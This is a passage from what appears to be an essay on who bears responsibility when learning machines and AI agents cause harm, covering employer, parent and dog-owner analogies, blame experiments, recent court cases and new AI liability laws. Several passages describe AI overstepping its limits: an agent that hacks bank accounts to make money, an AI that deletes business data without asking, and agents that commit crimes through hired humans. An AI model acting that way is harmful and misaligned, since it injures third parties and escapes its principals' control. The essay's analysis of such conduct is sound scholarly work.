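| Children grow into responsibility, and parents raise them for their own sake | Parents | Strengthens it, because a machine has no claim to freedom and never takes over |
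| A dog's nature precedes its owner, whereas people make machines | Animal owners | Strengthens the maker's |
| People have long experience of children and dogs | Parents and animal owners | Weakens the ordinary user's and strengthens the maker's |
| One fault can appear in every copy of a machine | All three | Strengthens the maker's |
| Machines act faster and reach further | All three | Weakens it for failing to step in, strengthens it for failing to set limits |
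| Makers can often update, withdraw or switch off machines | All three | Strengthens it for as long as they can do so |
| Developer, deployer and user share the overseer's role | Parents above all | Can weaken each one's, unless it is clear who has which duty |

### Employees can take the blame themselves

When a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver is to blame. The employer is also liable, which gives the cyclist someone else to claim from, usually with more money. If a machine drives the van, there is no driver to blame, but that alone does not make the employer blameworthy. Employers have rarely had to take on the blame for what their employees do, so the rules on employees are poor evidence that an overseer can take on the blame for what a machine does.

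Employees are a better guide to who pays for harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving generative AI, considers a rule under which courts would treat an AI system as an employee of the company that deploys it, making the company responsible for the system's entire share of the fault. If jurors put 60 per cent of the fault on the system, 30 per cent on the company and 10 per cent on the victim, the company would pay for 90 per cent of the loss. Without such a rule, the victim might receive less compensation because of the share assigned to the system. The study adds that the rule would prevent companies from using an AI system's "autonomy" as an excuse, just as they generally cannot use a human employee's.

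This calculation treats the machine as if it could be at fault. That fiction may be useful for deciding how much each party pays, but it doesn't give the cyclist anyone to resent.

Employers also benefit from their employees' consciences. Most drivers do not want to hurt anyone, and some would refuse to take out a van with bad brakes. A company that replaces its drivers with machines loses this protection and has to provide another, such as a device that stops the van from starting when the brakes are worn. The machines' lack of a conscience makes it harder to blame the company for a particular crash, but it also means the company has to take more precautions beforehand.

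### Why companies are a poor model

Some writers compare a machine to a company instead of an employee. Courts fine companies even though companies are not human, and legal scholars such as Lawrence Solum and Gabriel Hallevy have used this to argue that the law could hold machines responsible too. If they were right, the machine could bear some of the responsibility that would otherwise fall on its overseers.

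Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the comparison with companies fails because a company consists of people and acts through them, and an AI agent does not. One reason to punish a company is that its shareholders will then watch its managers more closely, and one reason not to is that punishment also hurts innocent people, such as the cleaners. Neither reason applies to a machine, which contains no such people.

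They give the example of a program that approves mortgages and follows racist patterns because a racist programmer wrote it. The programmer later gives up their racist beliefs, but the program goes on as before. If every member of a racist organisation gave up such beliefs, the organisation would change too.

Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that companies themselves are to blame for much. Even if a company can have intentions, those intentions may not have caused the harm. They imagine a mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can do it, the toddler in his arms picks up what looks like a toy gun and shoots the rival dead. The boss wanted this death but did not murder anyone. Most people would then ask who let a toddler have a loaded gun, and those who make the precedent argument ask much the same about learning machines.

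The argument is convincing, but it concerns only the responsibility of the machine itself, so it does not excuse the people in charge of it. In the mortgage example, a programmer who realizes that the program is racist and leaves it running, despite being able to correct it, is at fault in a new way.

Bhargava and Velasquez also criticise the idea of a "responsibility deficit", which some philosophers use to argue for blaming companies when no individual is to blame. They reply that a bad outcome does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear. Critics of Matthias could say the same about harm done by machines.

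### Machines that act through people

Some AI agents now act through people, though in 2019 it was reasonable to say that they did not. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes online platforms where an AI agent can hire a person to do a physical task. In February 2026, one agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

When a machine directs a human worker, the roles in the employee precedent are reversed, because the worker is an adult who can answer for the work and the boss cannot. A worker who knows that the job is part of a crime can be guilty whether the boss is a person or a machine. A worker who does not know is what criminal lawyers call an innocent agent, and the guilt belongs to whoever used them. In one old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders,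 but not his wife, of murder.

If an AI agent commits a crime by giving several people small jobs that each look harmless, those people may all be innocent. The law would normally blame whoever gave them the jobs, but the agent has no guilty mind in the legal sense. If its user wanted the crime, the user is guilty. But if the user asked only for something lawful, such as making money, and the agent chose a criminal way to do it, perhaps nobody intended the crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* finds a responsibility gap here.

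This gap covers only guilt that requires intent. The user may still be to blame for being reckless or careless, since giving an agent a credit card and the freedom to hire strangers is obviously risky. The user's position resembles that of an officer who arms a child and sends the child to fight.

These platforms also do little to improve the comparison with companies. The people an agent hires do not make up the agent or decide what it is for. The person carrying the Pepsi cannot reform the agent from within, the way employees can sometimes reform a company.

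### Children grow up

Parents have a reason to let their children take risks for the children's sake, not just for their own convenience. A child has to learn to climb stairs, cross roads and ride a bicycle, and will sometimes hurt other people while learning. Parents who kept a seven-year-old indoors to protect the neighbours' windows would be wronging the child. This is a large part of why it seems fair to excuse parents for harm their child causes when they have allowed only a reasonable amount of freedom.

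Limiting a robot pet's speed does not wrong the robot. In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), Sebastian Köhler points out that children have goals of their own, which reduces an adult's control over them, and that their interests matter morally, while current AI systems probably have no such interests. If he is right, the manufacturer cannot say that the robot needed to run around to develop. It can say that customers enjoy a robot that learns, but it is then weighing their enjoyment against other people's safety, as motorcycle makers do.

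The lack of anyone to blame for what a small child does is also temporary, because children grow up and become responsible for their own actions. Today's machines do not take over responsibility from their overseers in this way, so somebody has to stay in charge of them for as long as they run.

A learning machine could remain in use after its overseer is gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers a community that routinely lets a particular AI system settle some kinds of dispute. The community could keep relying on the system after its owner dies or disappears. It would then need to appoint someone to take charge of the machine, much as a guardian takes over the care of children whose parents have died.

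### The nature of a dog

The philosopher John Sullins compares robots to guide dogs in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006). He is willing to call dogs a technology because people have bred them for human purposes for so long. When a guide dog does its job well, people praise both the dog and its trainer. Sullins suggests that an autonomous robot might likewise share moral responsibility with its programmers, though this would presumably leave the programmers with less.

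Balogh, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Probing Networked Agency*, replies that a dog has a nature of its own before anyone trains it. Dogs of the same breed behave alike even when raised in very different homes, and even the best trainer has to work with their existing tendencies. People create a machine's nature from the start. Balogh concludes that a guide dog can be partly responsible for what it does but a robot cannot, so responsibility for the robot should always fall on the people who make or use it. Balogh thinks this holds even if the robot learns, because people also designed how it learns.

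Balogh also worries that people might exploit Sullins's comparison. For example, somebody could tamper with a spouse's self-driving car to collect the life insurance, hoping that others would put some of the blame on the car.

The argument about breeds is odd, because people created the breeds. Having a nature that people did not create also doesn't make something responsible. If it did, rivers would be responsible for floods. But Balogh only needs to show that people have more influence over what they make than over what they find, not that dogs are responsible. We would expect more of an explanation from a breeder who deliberately bred aggressive dogs than from an owner whose dog turned out to be aggressive.

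Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio base an argument about liability on the same difference in *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018). The University of Bergen's summary of their article mentions that people can train both robots and animals, become attached to both and get hurt by both. But animals, unlike robots, are living things that can suffer.

Like those who want to apply animal law to robots, Johnson and Verdicchio think makers and owners should not escape liability, but their reason is different. They argue that strict liability and negligence are relevant because robots are "manufactured products with some degree of unpredictability", and that the comparison with animals only obscures this. An owner influences a dog by training it, whereas a manufacturer influences a robot by creating it. They add that people have complete knowledge of a robot's circuits, that human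 coders wrote its software, and that even a robot that learns depends on people to set it up and train it.

John Danaher partly defends the comparison in *Are robots like animals* (2019), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He thinks the contrast between natural dogs and artificial robots is misleading. People have shaped dogs through many generations of breeding, and robot designers rely on materials and techniques from earlier generations of engineers. He also disputes that people know robots completely, because teams usually build robots using existing components, and some of the software is impossible for people to interpret.

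Danaher is right about this. Coders write the program that learns, but they do not write what it learns, and they cannot easily find that out by reading a neural network's weights. Johnson and Verdicchio's claim of complete knowledge, which would be true of a washing machine, is therefore not true of the learning machines that worried Matthias.

Danaher is less convincing when he argues that even detailed knowledge would not make people responsible. He observes that scientists have mapped the genes and nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* without becoming responsible for what it does. But those scientists did not design the worm or sell it to families with children. Knowledge matters much more to responsibility when the people who have it also decided to put something where it could do harm.

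Danaher's best point is that how much control people can demand of an animal's owner depends partly on what the owner owes to the animal. The neuroscientist José Delgado implanted electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it as it charged at him. Dog owners could in principle use similar technology to prevent bites, but the law does not require this, and Danaher thinks the main reason is that it would be cruel. Animals deserve some freedom from human control.

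This gives us a better reason than Johnson and Verdicchio's to expect more of a robot's overseers. They can sensibly fit a robot with a remote stop button, which would be cruel to do to a dog. The maker of a robot pet therefore has fewer excuses than the owner of a real one, at least until robots have moral status. Danaher leaves open whether some robots might have it, and thinks people should judge this by how the robots behave. If some did, their overseers might have to give them a little of the freedom that dog owners give their dogs.

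He also thinks the comparison is useful against the view that a robot's autonomy must excuse its manufacturer. Horses are autonomous too, and owners still pay when their horses knock over market stalls. That seems a fair use of the comparison, because an analogy doesn't have to be exact to refute a claim as general as "nobody can be liable for something that acts on its own".

### Familiar risks and unfamiliar machines

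Dog owners also benefit from other people's knowledge of dogs. Most adults understand a growl, and many know not to disturb a dog while it is eating. There is no comparable sign that a robot pet is about to change the way it walks, so an owner who fails to anticipate the change is easier to excuse than a dog owner who ignores a growl.

Unfamiliarity is more often a reason for the maker to be careful. Köhler compares people who sell AI systems to people who breed and train police dogs. A trainer has to prepare the dog for its work, warn the police about the risks and make sure the officers know how to handle it. Köhler thinks similar rules should apply to AI, and that they should be stricter because designers and users have more control over an AI system than over a dog.

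He also distinguishes two things people may mean by calling a machine unpredictable. Sometimes nobody can predict what it will do at all. This is harmless in a chess program, but sending out an armed robot that unpredictable would be reckless. More often, the designers have tested a machine and know it is reliable, but cannot rule out an accident. The same is true of a well-trained dog. If there is a five per cent chance that an innocent bystander will get hurt, Köhler sees no moral difference between taking that chance with a dog and taking it with a machine. Like Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, he calls the harm an accident if the risk was low enough and everyone took proper care.

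Köhler's example works because the five per cent is known. People have had thousands of years to learn roughly how dangerous dogs are, but the seller of a new machine has to find out how dangerous it is, because an ordinary customer cannot.

### Whether machines still learn after release

Matthias's argument was about machines that keep learning while people use them, just as dogs and children keep learning. Most of today's leading AI models do not learn in quite this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which a company trains a model, fixes its weights, tests it and then releases it. Conversations with users do not change the weights. The company may later use those conversations to train a new version, but it can test that version before releasing it.

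A chatbot that seems to have learned a user's name has only looked it up in a separate database. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

Notes can still make a large difference. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave AI agents 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank and let them try each one four times. The weights stayed the same, but after each attempt the agent could write itself a short rule about what to do in that situation. An agent that was told only whether it had succeeded did 1.6 times as well as one without a memory. An agent that also received the right answer after a failure did 2.6 times as well, and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without a memory had never solved. The researchers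 work for a company that makes such memory systems, so they had an interest in the result. But *RIZZ* (2026), which presents a different system, also assumes that an agent's weights stay fixed and that any adaptation happens outside them.

Some systems are partial exceptions. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains one of its models on how real users respond to it and can produce a new version every five hours. Each version is a separate release, but five hours leaves little time for testing. Social media algorithms already adjust to users continuously, according to Transformer. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes a range of methods. Some robots keep notes or revise their own programs, others change their weights temporarily, and some keep the changed weights for later tasks. A robot pet that teaches itself to gallop is therefore still a realistic example.

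More such machines may be coming. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

Fixed weights remove part of Matthias's argument, because the company can test the exact model it will sell. It can no longer say that the model became dangerous by changing itself after it was sold, although the model is still not predictable, as the July 2026 incident showed.

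The notes do change after release, but people can read them. The rules in the bank experiment were in ordinary English, and although nobody checked them during the experiment, a real bank could have an employee do so. If an agent had written itself a rule to promise every angry customer a refund, the bank could hardly claim that it had no way of knowing, and it could delete the rule.

Learning that changes the weights is much harder to inspect or undo. The Oxford article imagines a coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. It sometimes refuses a request because it suspects a cyberattack, and the user protests that the work is legitimate. The user is usually telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often. After six months it may help people it would once have turned away, although nobody intended this and the safety tests were run on an earlier version.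 This is a modern form of Matthias's argument, and a good one. If the assistant then helped a criminal, it would be hard to tell whether the original training or the later learning was the cause.

But somebody has to decide that a machine will learn like this. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for models to keep changing their own weights after release, says that the main drawback is "loss of certification", because all the tests and approvals apply to one particular set of weights. A company that lets a model keep learning can therefore foresee that it will soon be selling something it has not tested, even though it cannot foresee everything the model will learn.

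### Copies, speed and the off switch

Copies of a model share its faults, so the maker is much better placed than any single owner to discover them, as with the 50,000 robot pets. Copying therefore shifts responsibility from the owner towards the maker.

Machines can also share what they learn after release. Tablan and colleagues let each of two different models read notes the other had written. Compared with having no notes, one model improved by about 22 percentage points and the other by about 7. A harmful lesson could presumably spread in the same way. A company that runs a shared memory for other people's machines would then be rather like a trainer with access to many owners' dogs, and it would be strange to treat the company as only a storage service.

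Speed makes it harder to blame an overseer for failing to step in. A dog owner can pull on the lead, but an AI agent can send a thousand emails before anyone has read the first. The overseer has to prevent the harm earlier, by limiting how many emails the agent may send without approval. Employers already set such limits for people. A company that lets a new clerk transfer any amount of money without a second signature cannot excuse itself by saying that the clerk worked quickly.

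The stakes also rise with the number of systems that depend on a machine. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that a responsibility gap becomes especially serious when many other systems come to depend on one agent in a fragile network. Other systems have never depended on a dog in this way. The more that depends on a machine, the more its overseers should do to make sure that other systems can manage without it.

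Makers can correct machines from a distance, which has no real parallel in the precedents. Parents cannot remove a child's bad habit remotely, and a breeder cannot do so for every puppy already sold. If a manufacturer can slow down all its robots overnight after one causes an accident, it is much more responsible for a second accident than a breeder would be for a second bite. But once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot change or recall other people's copies. The decision to publish is its last chance to prevent harm from those copies, and it is responsible for making that decision carefully, much as the driver with epilepsy is responsible for deciding to drive.

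### Nobody is quite the parent

Parents usually teach and watch over their children themselves. When a childminder takes over for the afternoon, everyone knows who is in charge and until when. But one company may develop a learning machine while another deploys it and a third party uses it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares using an AI agent with the ordinary relationship between a client and a human agent. When a landlord instructs an estate agent, only those two are involved. When someone asks an AI agent to book a holiday, the developer is also involved, because the developer has already told the agent what it may and may not do. If the holiday goes badly wrong, the user and the developer can each point to the other's instructions.

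*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns that responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force. This danger is real but not new. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, points out that distributing responsibility is not a problem specific to AI. Even Sullins's guide dog has a breeder, a trainer, someone who designed the training programme and a blind person holding the harness. If the dog leads its owner into traffic, these people may disagree about whose fault it was, but nobody concludes that no one was responsible for the dog.

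The arrangement works for guide dogs partly because each person's job is fairly clear. Suppose Matthias's robot pet came out today. Its manufacturer trained it, another company runs a memory that all the robots share, and the owners bought it last week. A robot in another city finds that galloping saves its battery and records this in the shared memory. The owners' robot retrieves the record, starts to gallop and injures the neighbour's son.

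The owners could not have known about the note. The memory company could have checked it, but may have thought that safety was the manufacturer's business. The manufacturer could have limited the robot's speed whatever the notes said, but may have relied on the memory company to filter them. Unlike the people in Matthias's story, both companies could have prevented the injury by ordinary means, and each had some reason to expect trouble. If each left it to the other, the boy's parents can blame both. They would have a harder case if the companies had agreed on who would check the notes, and that company had checked them carefully but still missed this one.

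## Whether courts, lawmakers and the public have adapted

Tigard's claim that people adjust how they hold one another responsible is partly a prediction, so we can compare it with what people do. If he is right, ordinary people should have some idea whom to blame when a machine does harm, and courts and lawmakers should be finding someone to hold responsible.

### Robots, pets, children and employees

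In *The Double Standard of Ownership*, Washington and Friedman (2025) compared blame for the owners of robots and pets with blame for parents and employers in three experiments with 746 US residents. In the first, 165 participants read about a character called Ari who wanders away from Kenny in a park. In one version, Ari runs off with a little boy's teddy bear, and participants marked on a scale whether Ari or Kenny deserved more blame if Ari was Kenny's pet, robot, child or employee. In the other, Ari gives the bear back, and participants rated praise. Those who rated blame put most of it on Kenny when Ari was a pet, robot or child, but mostly blamed Ari when Ari was an employee.

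Kenny might have seemed careless for letting Ari wander off, so the story in the second experiment is set in a gated back garden. An elderly neighbour with dementia walks in, and Ari attacks him. Of the 179 participants, those who read this version rated how much blame Ari and the person in charge each deserved, from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal). They gave the robot's owner about one point more than the robot, and the pet's owner 0.9 points more than the pet. Parents and their eleven-year-olds received similar ratings, while a security guard received 1.6 points more than the employer.

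These results support the precedent argument. Participants treated a robot's owner much like a dog's owner, although presumably few of them had ever encountered a robot that attacks people. The results are less useful for predicting how people would judge a careful overseer. The stories described no precautions by the owner beyond the gate, and participants may have assumed that anyone whose robot attacks a confused old man has been careless. The stories also did not include a manufacturer whom participants could blame.

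The remaining participants read a version in which the intruder was a criminal, and rated how much praise those involved deserved. They praised the robot more than its owner, and the child much more than the parent. Goetze suggests that engineers can take some credit for the good their machines do, as proud parents do for their children, but these participants gave parents rather little praise.

### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

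Blaming a machine may or may not lead people to blame its user less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system chooses to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the system an average of 78 and the user 45. They also thought the system was better able than the user to foresee the harm.

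A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame falls as the machine's rises, but this need not mean that blaming the machine replaces blaming the user. A user who orders a bank robbery has done something much worse than one who asks for money, and would deserve more blame even if nobody blamed machines. More surprisingly, the user in the last row asked for neither the money nor the hacking, and still received almost half the maximum blame. Many participants apparently thought that using such a system was itself a reason for some blame, which is close to Lauwaert and Oimann's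 view.

The same difficulty affects *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, an experiment that randomly assigned 300 people to read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a seven-point scale, the human's responsibility rating fell from 5.6 in the low version to 3.9 in the high version, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The AI's rating rose by more than the human's fell, so participants were not simply dividing a fixed amount of responsibility. But the human in the high version also had less authority over the decision, which is a reasonable ground for holding them less responsible.

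To test whether the machine itself takes blame away from people, researchers must keep the people's conduct the same and change only the machine. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) came close to this. It describes a farming company whose robot, Jarvis, uses a new fertiliser despite calculating a 20 per cent chance that it will pollute the groundwater. In one version Jarvis has no concept of pollution or human health. In the others it has both concepts and can form hypotheses about what people are thinking. The 347 participants blamed the more sophisticated robots more, and judged the company less reckless for using them. They also blamed the company less, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

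Even this does not necessarily mean that participants used the robot as a scapegoat. A company takes a bigger risk by letting a machine spread chemicals if the machine has no concept of human health than if it can at least take the effects on neighbours into account.

Some better evidence suggests that blame can shift between people and machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants about driving, medicine and war. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, and either could break a rule. Participants blamed whichever had broken it, and were no more lenient toward the machine than toward the human. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they tended to blame the other. Carro and Lagnado found that blame can also shift between people. When they added the system's developer to their story, participants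 saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but saw the AI as no less of one.

### Experiments on bail decisions and pollution

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments based on real bail cases from Broward County, Florida. Each participant read about eight defendants. In one experiment, with 200 people, either a program or a human adviser told the judge whether to grant bail. In the other, with 194, either a program or a human judge made the decision. Participants blamed programs and humans about equally, but did not blame either very much. They considered humans more responsible for doing the job properly. Of the eight kinds of responsibility in the study, participants most strongly demanded that the adviser or decision-maker, whether program or human, justify the decision.

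Lima and colleagues asked participants only about the person or program that gave the advice or made the decision. A participant who blamed the program for bad advice may have placed just as much blame on the judge who followed it, or on the company that sold the program.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer told 513 participants about a polluting fertiliser used by an agent called Jarvis, who was described as a human employee, a company or a robot. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and people living nearby either fell ill or were saved by a rainy season. Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more than the type of agent or the outcome. Participants blamed a robot that knew about the pollution much more than a human who did not.

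When people fell ill, however, participants blamed the robot less than a human or a company that had done the same thing. They even blamed it less than a robot that had done the same thing but been lucky with the weather, though this difference was small and could have been due to chance in the version where Jarvis did not know about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suspect that when there are real victims, people look for a human who is "*really* responsible". If so, Danaher was right that people will want a culprit, but they may be less willing to accept a robot as one than he feared.

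The demand for justifications could also draw attention away from developers. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that a program that gives reasons for its decisions will seem more blameworthy, and that its developers may then escape notice. Explanations may also shift responsibility to the people affected. If a hiring program tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the result, the applicant may seem to have been in control all along. These are arguments, not experimental results, but they point to a real difference between a program listing reasons and a company answering for having used it. The paper recommends binding regulation because developers might otherwise use explanations to avoid responsibility.

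### Where the machine's share goes

In a real trial, jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* examines what jurors do with the blame they would have given it. The researchers asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

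About 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the business data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Participants who thought of AI systems in general as having minds were hardly more likely than others to blame this one.

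Three participants began with identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript and then went different ways.

| Verdict | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

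The first participant assigned the AI's entire share of the blame to the company, as a court would if it treated the AI as the company's employee. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third blamed the company less than before. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law deducted the victim's own share, the victim could recover $90,000 under the first verdict and $75,000 under the third. In the few American states where any fault by the victim rules out compensation, the victim would recover nothing under any of the three verdicts.

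In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Most of these shifts were no larger than would result from scaling up everyone else's share proportionally. Under a stricter test that allows for this, 26 of 95 verdicts still shifted extra blame away from the company.

Small shifts in how jurors divide fault can change the outcome of a case. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer above the 60 per cent threshold at which the victim could collect full damages from it. If the employee had been an AI system, jurors would have had to divide its 19 per cent among the other parties, and the employer might have stayed below the threshold.

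The researchers suggest letting victims collect everything they are owed from any one company or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when the user has no money, but it would not help a victim like the third participant's, because the law would still deduct the victim's own share first.

The results give some support to both sides of the philosophical dispute. Nearly two thirds of participants never blamed the AI and readily divided all the fault among people and companies. But a sizeable minority thought some of the fault did not belong to anyone a court could hold liable, and when the researchers required them to assign it anyway, they often assigned some to the victim. Matthias might call this an unjust attempt to close a responsibility gap.

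### Two decisions under the old rules

Courts have already decided such cases without any special law on AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that the passenger could claim the discount after the flight, and Air Canada refused to pay. The passenger took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, which understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

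The stakes were much higher in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025. In 2019 a man driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said it would appeal.

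The software received no share of the blame in either case. The Tesla jury also punished a company heavily, which is relevant to Danaher's fear that people who want to punish someone for a machine's conduct will find nobody suitable.

Matthias worried about cases in which nobody had made a mistake, but each of these defendants had made an ordinary one. Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answer with its own website. Tesla knew that drivers stop paying attention, and the jury heard evidence about where the company let Autopilot run and how it had advertised it. The decisions show that a court will not excuse a company merely because a machine was involved, but they do not show what a court would do if the company had made no mistake.

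### What the new laws change

California has since rejected Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that other people were at fault.

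This separates two arguments that are often made together. Sparrow thinks the commander is not responsible because the weapon makes its own choice, and a Californian defendant can no longer use that kind of excuse. Matthias thinks the maker is not responsible because nobody could have predicted what the machine would learn, and a defendant in a negligence case can still argue this. If the robot pet had injured the neighbour's son in Los Angeles, its manufacturer could not argue that the robot itself decided to gallop, but could still argue that nobody could have known it would.

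Colorado has dealt with the problem of an automated system having several overseers. In 2026 it replaced its AI Act with a law that, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, covers discrimination claims about important decisions an automated system helped make. The law divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their blame. This gives each a reason to check what the other is doing, but a victim still has to show that discrimination occurred and who contributed to it.

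The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* notes that no American jurisdiction has a strict rule of this kind for AI products.

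Matthias's example depended on the claim that the robot had no defect because it had learned as Sony intended. The directive makes that claim much harder to defend. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one.

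Manufacturers keep one important defence. They are not liable if nobody, inside or outside the company, could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of product. It would be difficult to use for the galloping robot, since any engineer could have worked out that a robot free to change its speed might hit a child too hard. The defence is more plausible for a robot that learns to whimper at night and makes a child ill from lack of sleep.

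Even then, the defence has a time limit. It covers the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update its learning robots still controls them. Once complaints about whimpering have made the defect discoverable, the company can no longer rely on the fact that nobody knew about it when the first robot was sold. The first child's family might get nothing, however, so European lawmakers have left open a small version of the gap Matthias described, in liability as well as in blame.

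### Whether a new law is evidence of a gap

Believers in responsibility gaps can ask why lawmakers needed new rules if the old ones were good enough, but sceptics can reply that lawmakers adapt by writing new rules.

Neither reading fits all of these laws. AB 316 removes a defence, but a defence can be worth removing even if it rarely succeeds. Air Canada tried a similar defence and lost, though no statute barred it, so lawmakers may only have wanted to prevent needless arguments. The European directive, by contrast, replaced rules under which a manufacturer could plausibly have argued that software was not a product, or that a robot which learned as intended had no defect. Some victims could have gone without compensation, and the new rules make that less likely. It seems that there was a gap in liability and that lawmakers have closed most of it.

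That is a success for the precedent argument, but it does not quite match Tigard's description of responsibility as a flexible process that can already include new technology. The European rules arrived two decades after Matthias's article, and only because officials drafted them and politicians voted for them. Johnson's account fits this better, since she said that whether a gap arises depends on what people decide to accept. They could have decided otherwise, and in 2025 the European Commission did withdraw another proposal, a directive to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI.

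The claim that practice has adapted also risks becoming impossible to refute. If a new law is taken to show that practice adapts, and the absence of one to show that it had no need to, nothing could count against the claim. A fairer test would be whether victims regularly go years without compensation or an explanation, or whether courts begin to accept that the machine did it and nobody else has to answer for it. The two decisions above go the other way, though they are a small sample.

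Shipping law suggests how far the law could adapt to AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It then harms someone, and there is nobody to sue. Shipowners were similarly hard to sue when they lived abroad or hid behind chains of companies. Shipping law allows the victim to sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the debt. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or order someone to shut it down.

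Suing an ownerless agent, the way people sue ships, might work as long as the agent had money. But people don't blame a ship for a collision, and suing the agent would not help a victim who wanted someone to blame. The person who set the agent running knew it would outlive them, and would be a better target for blame even after their death.

### A proof that accountability is impossible

If Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, are right, there are cases that no amount of legal reform could settle. They use a mathematical model of groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility among the members:

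1. A member bears responsibility for a kind of outcome only if what they did made a difference to its probability.
2. A member's share cannot be greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
3. At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The trouble arises in loops, such as when a diagnostic program passes its results to a treatment program, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and the doctor's response goes back to the first program. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a program's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it does something its supervisor would have been unlikely to do, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the least autonomous program in the loop scores *a*, they argue, no member of the loop can predict the loop's output with a probability above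 1 − *a*.

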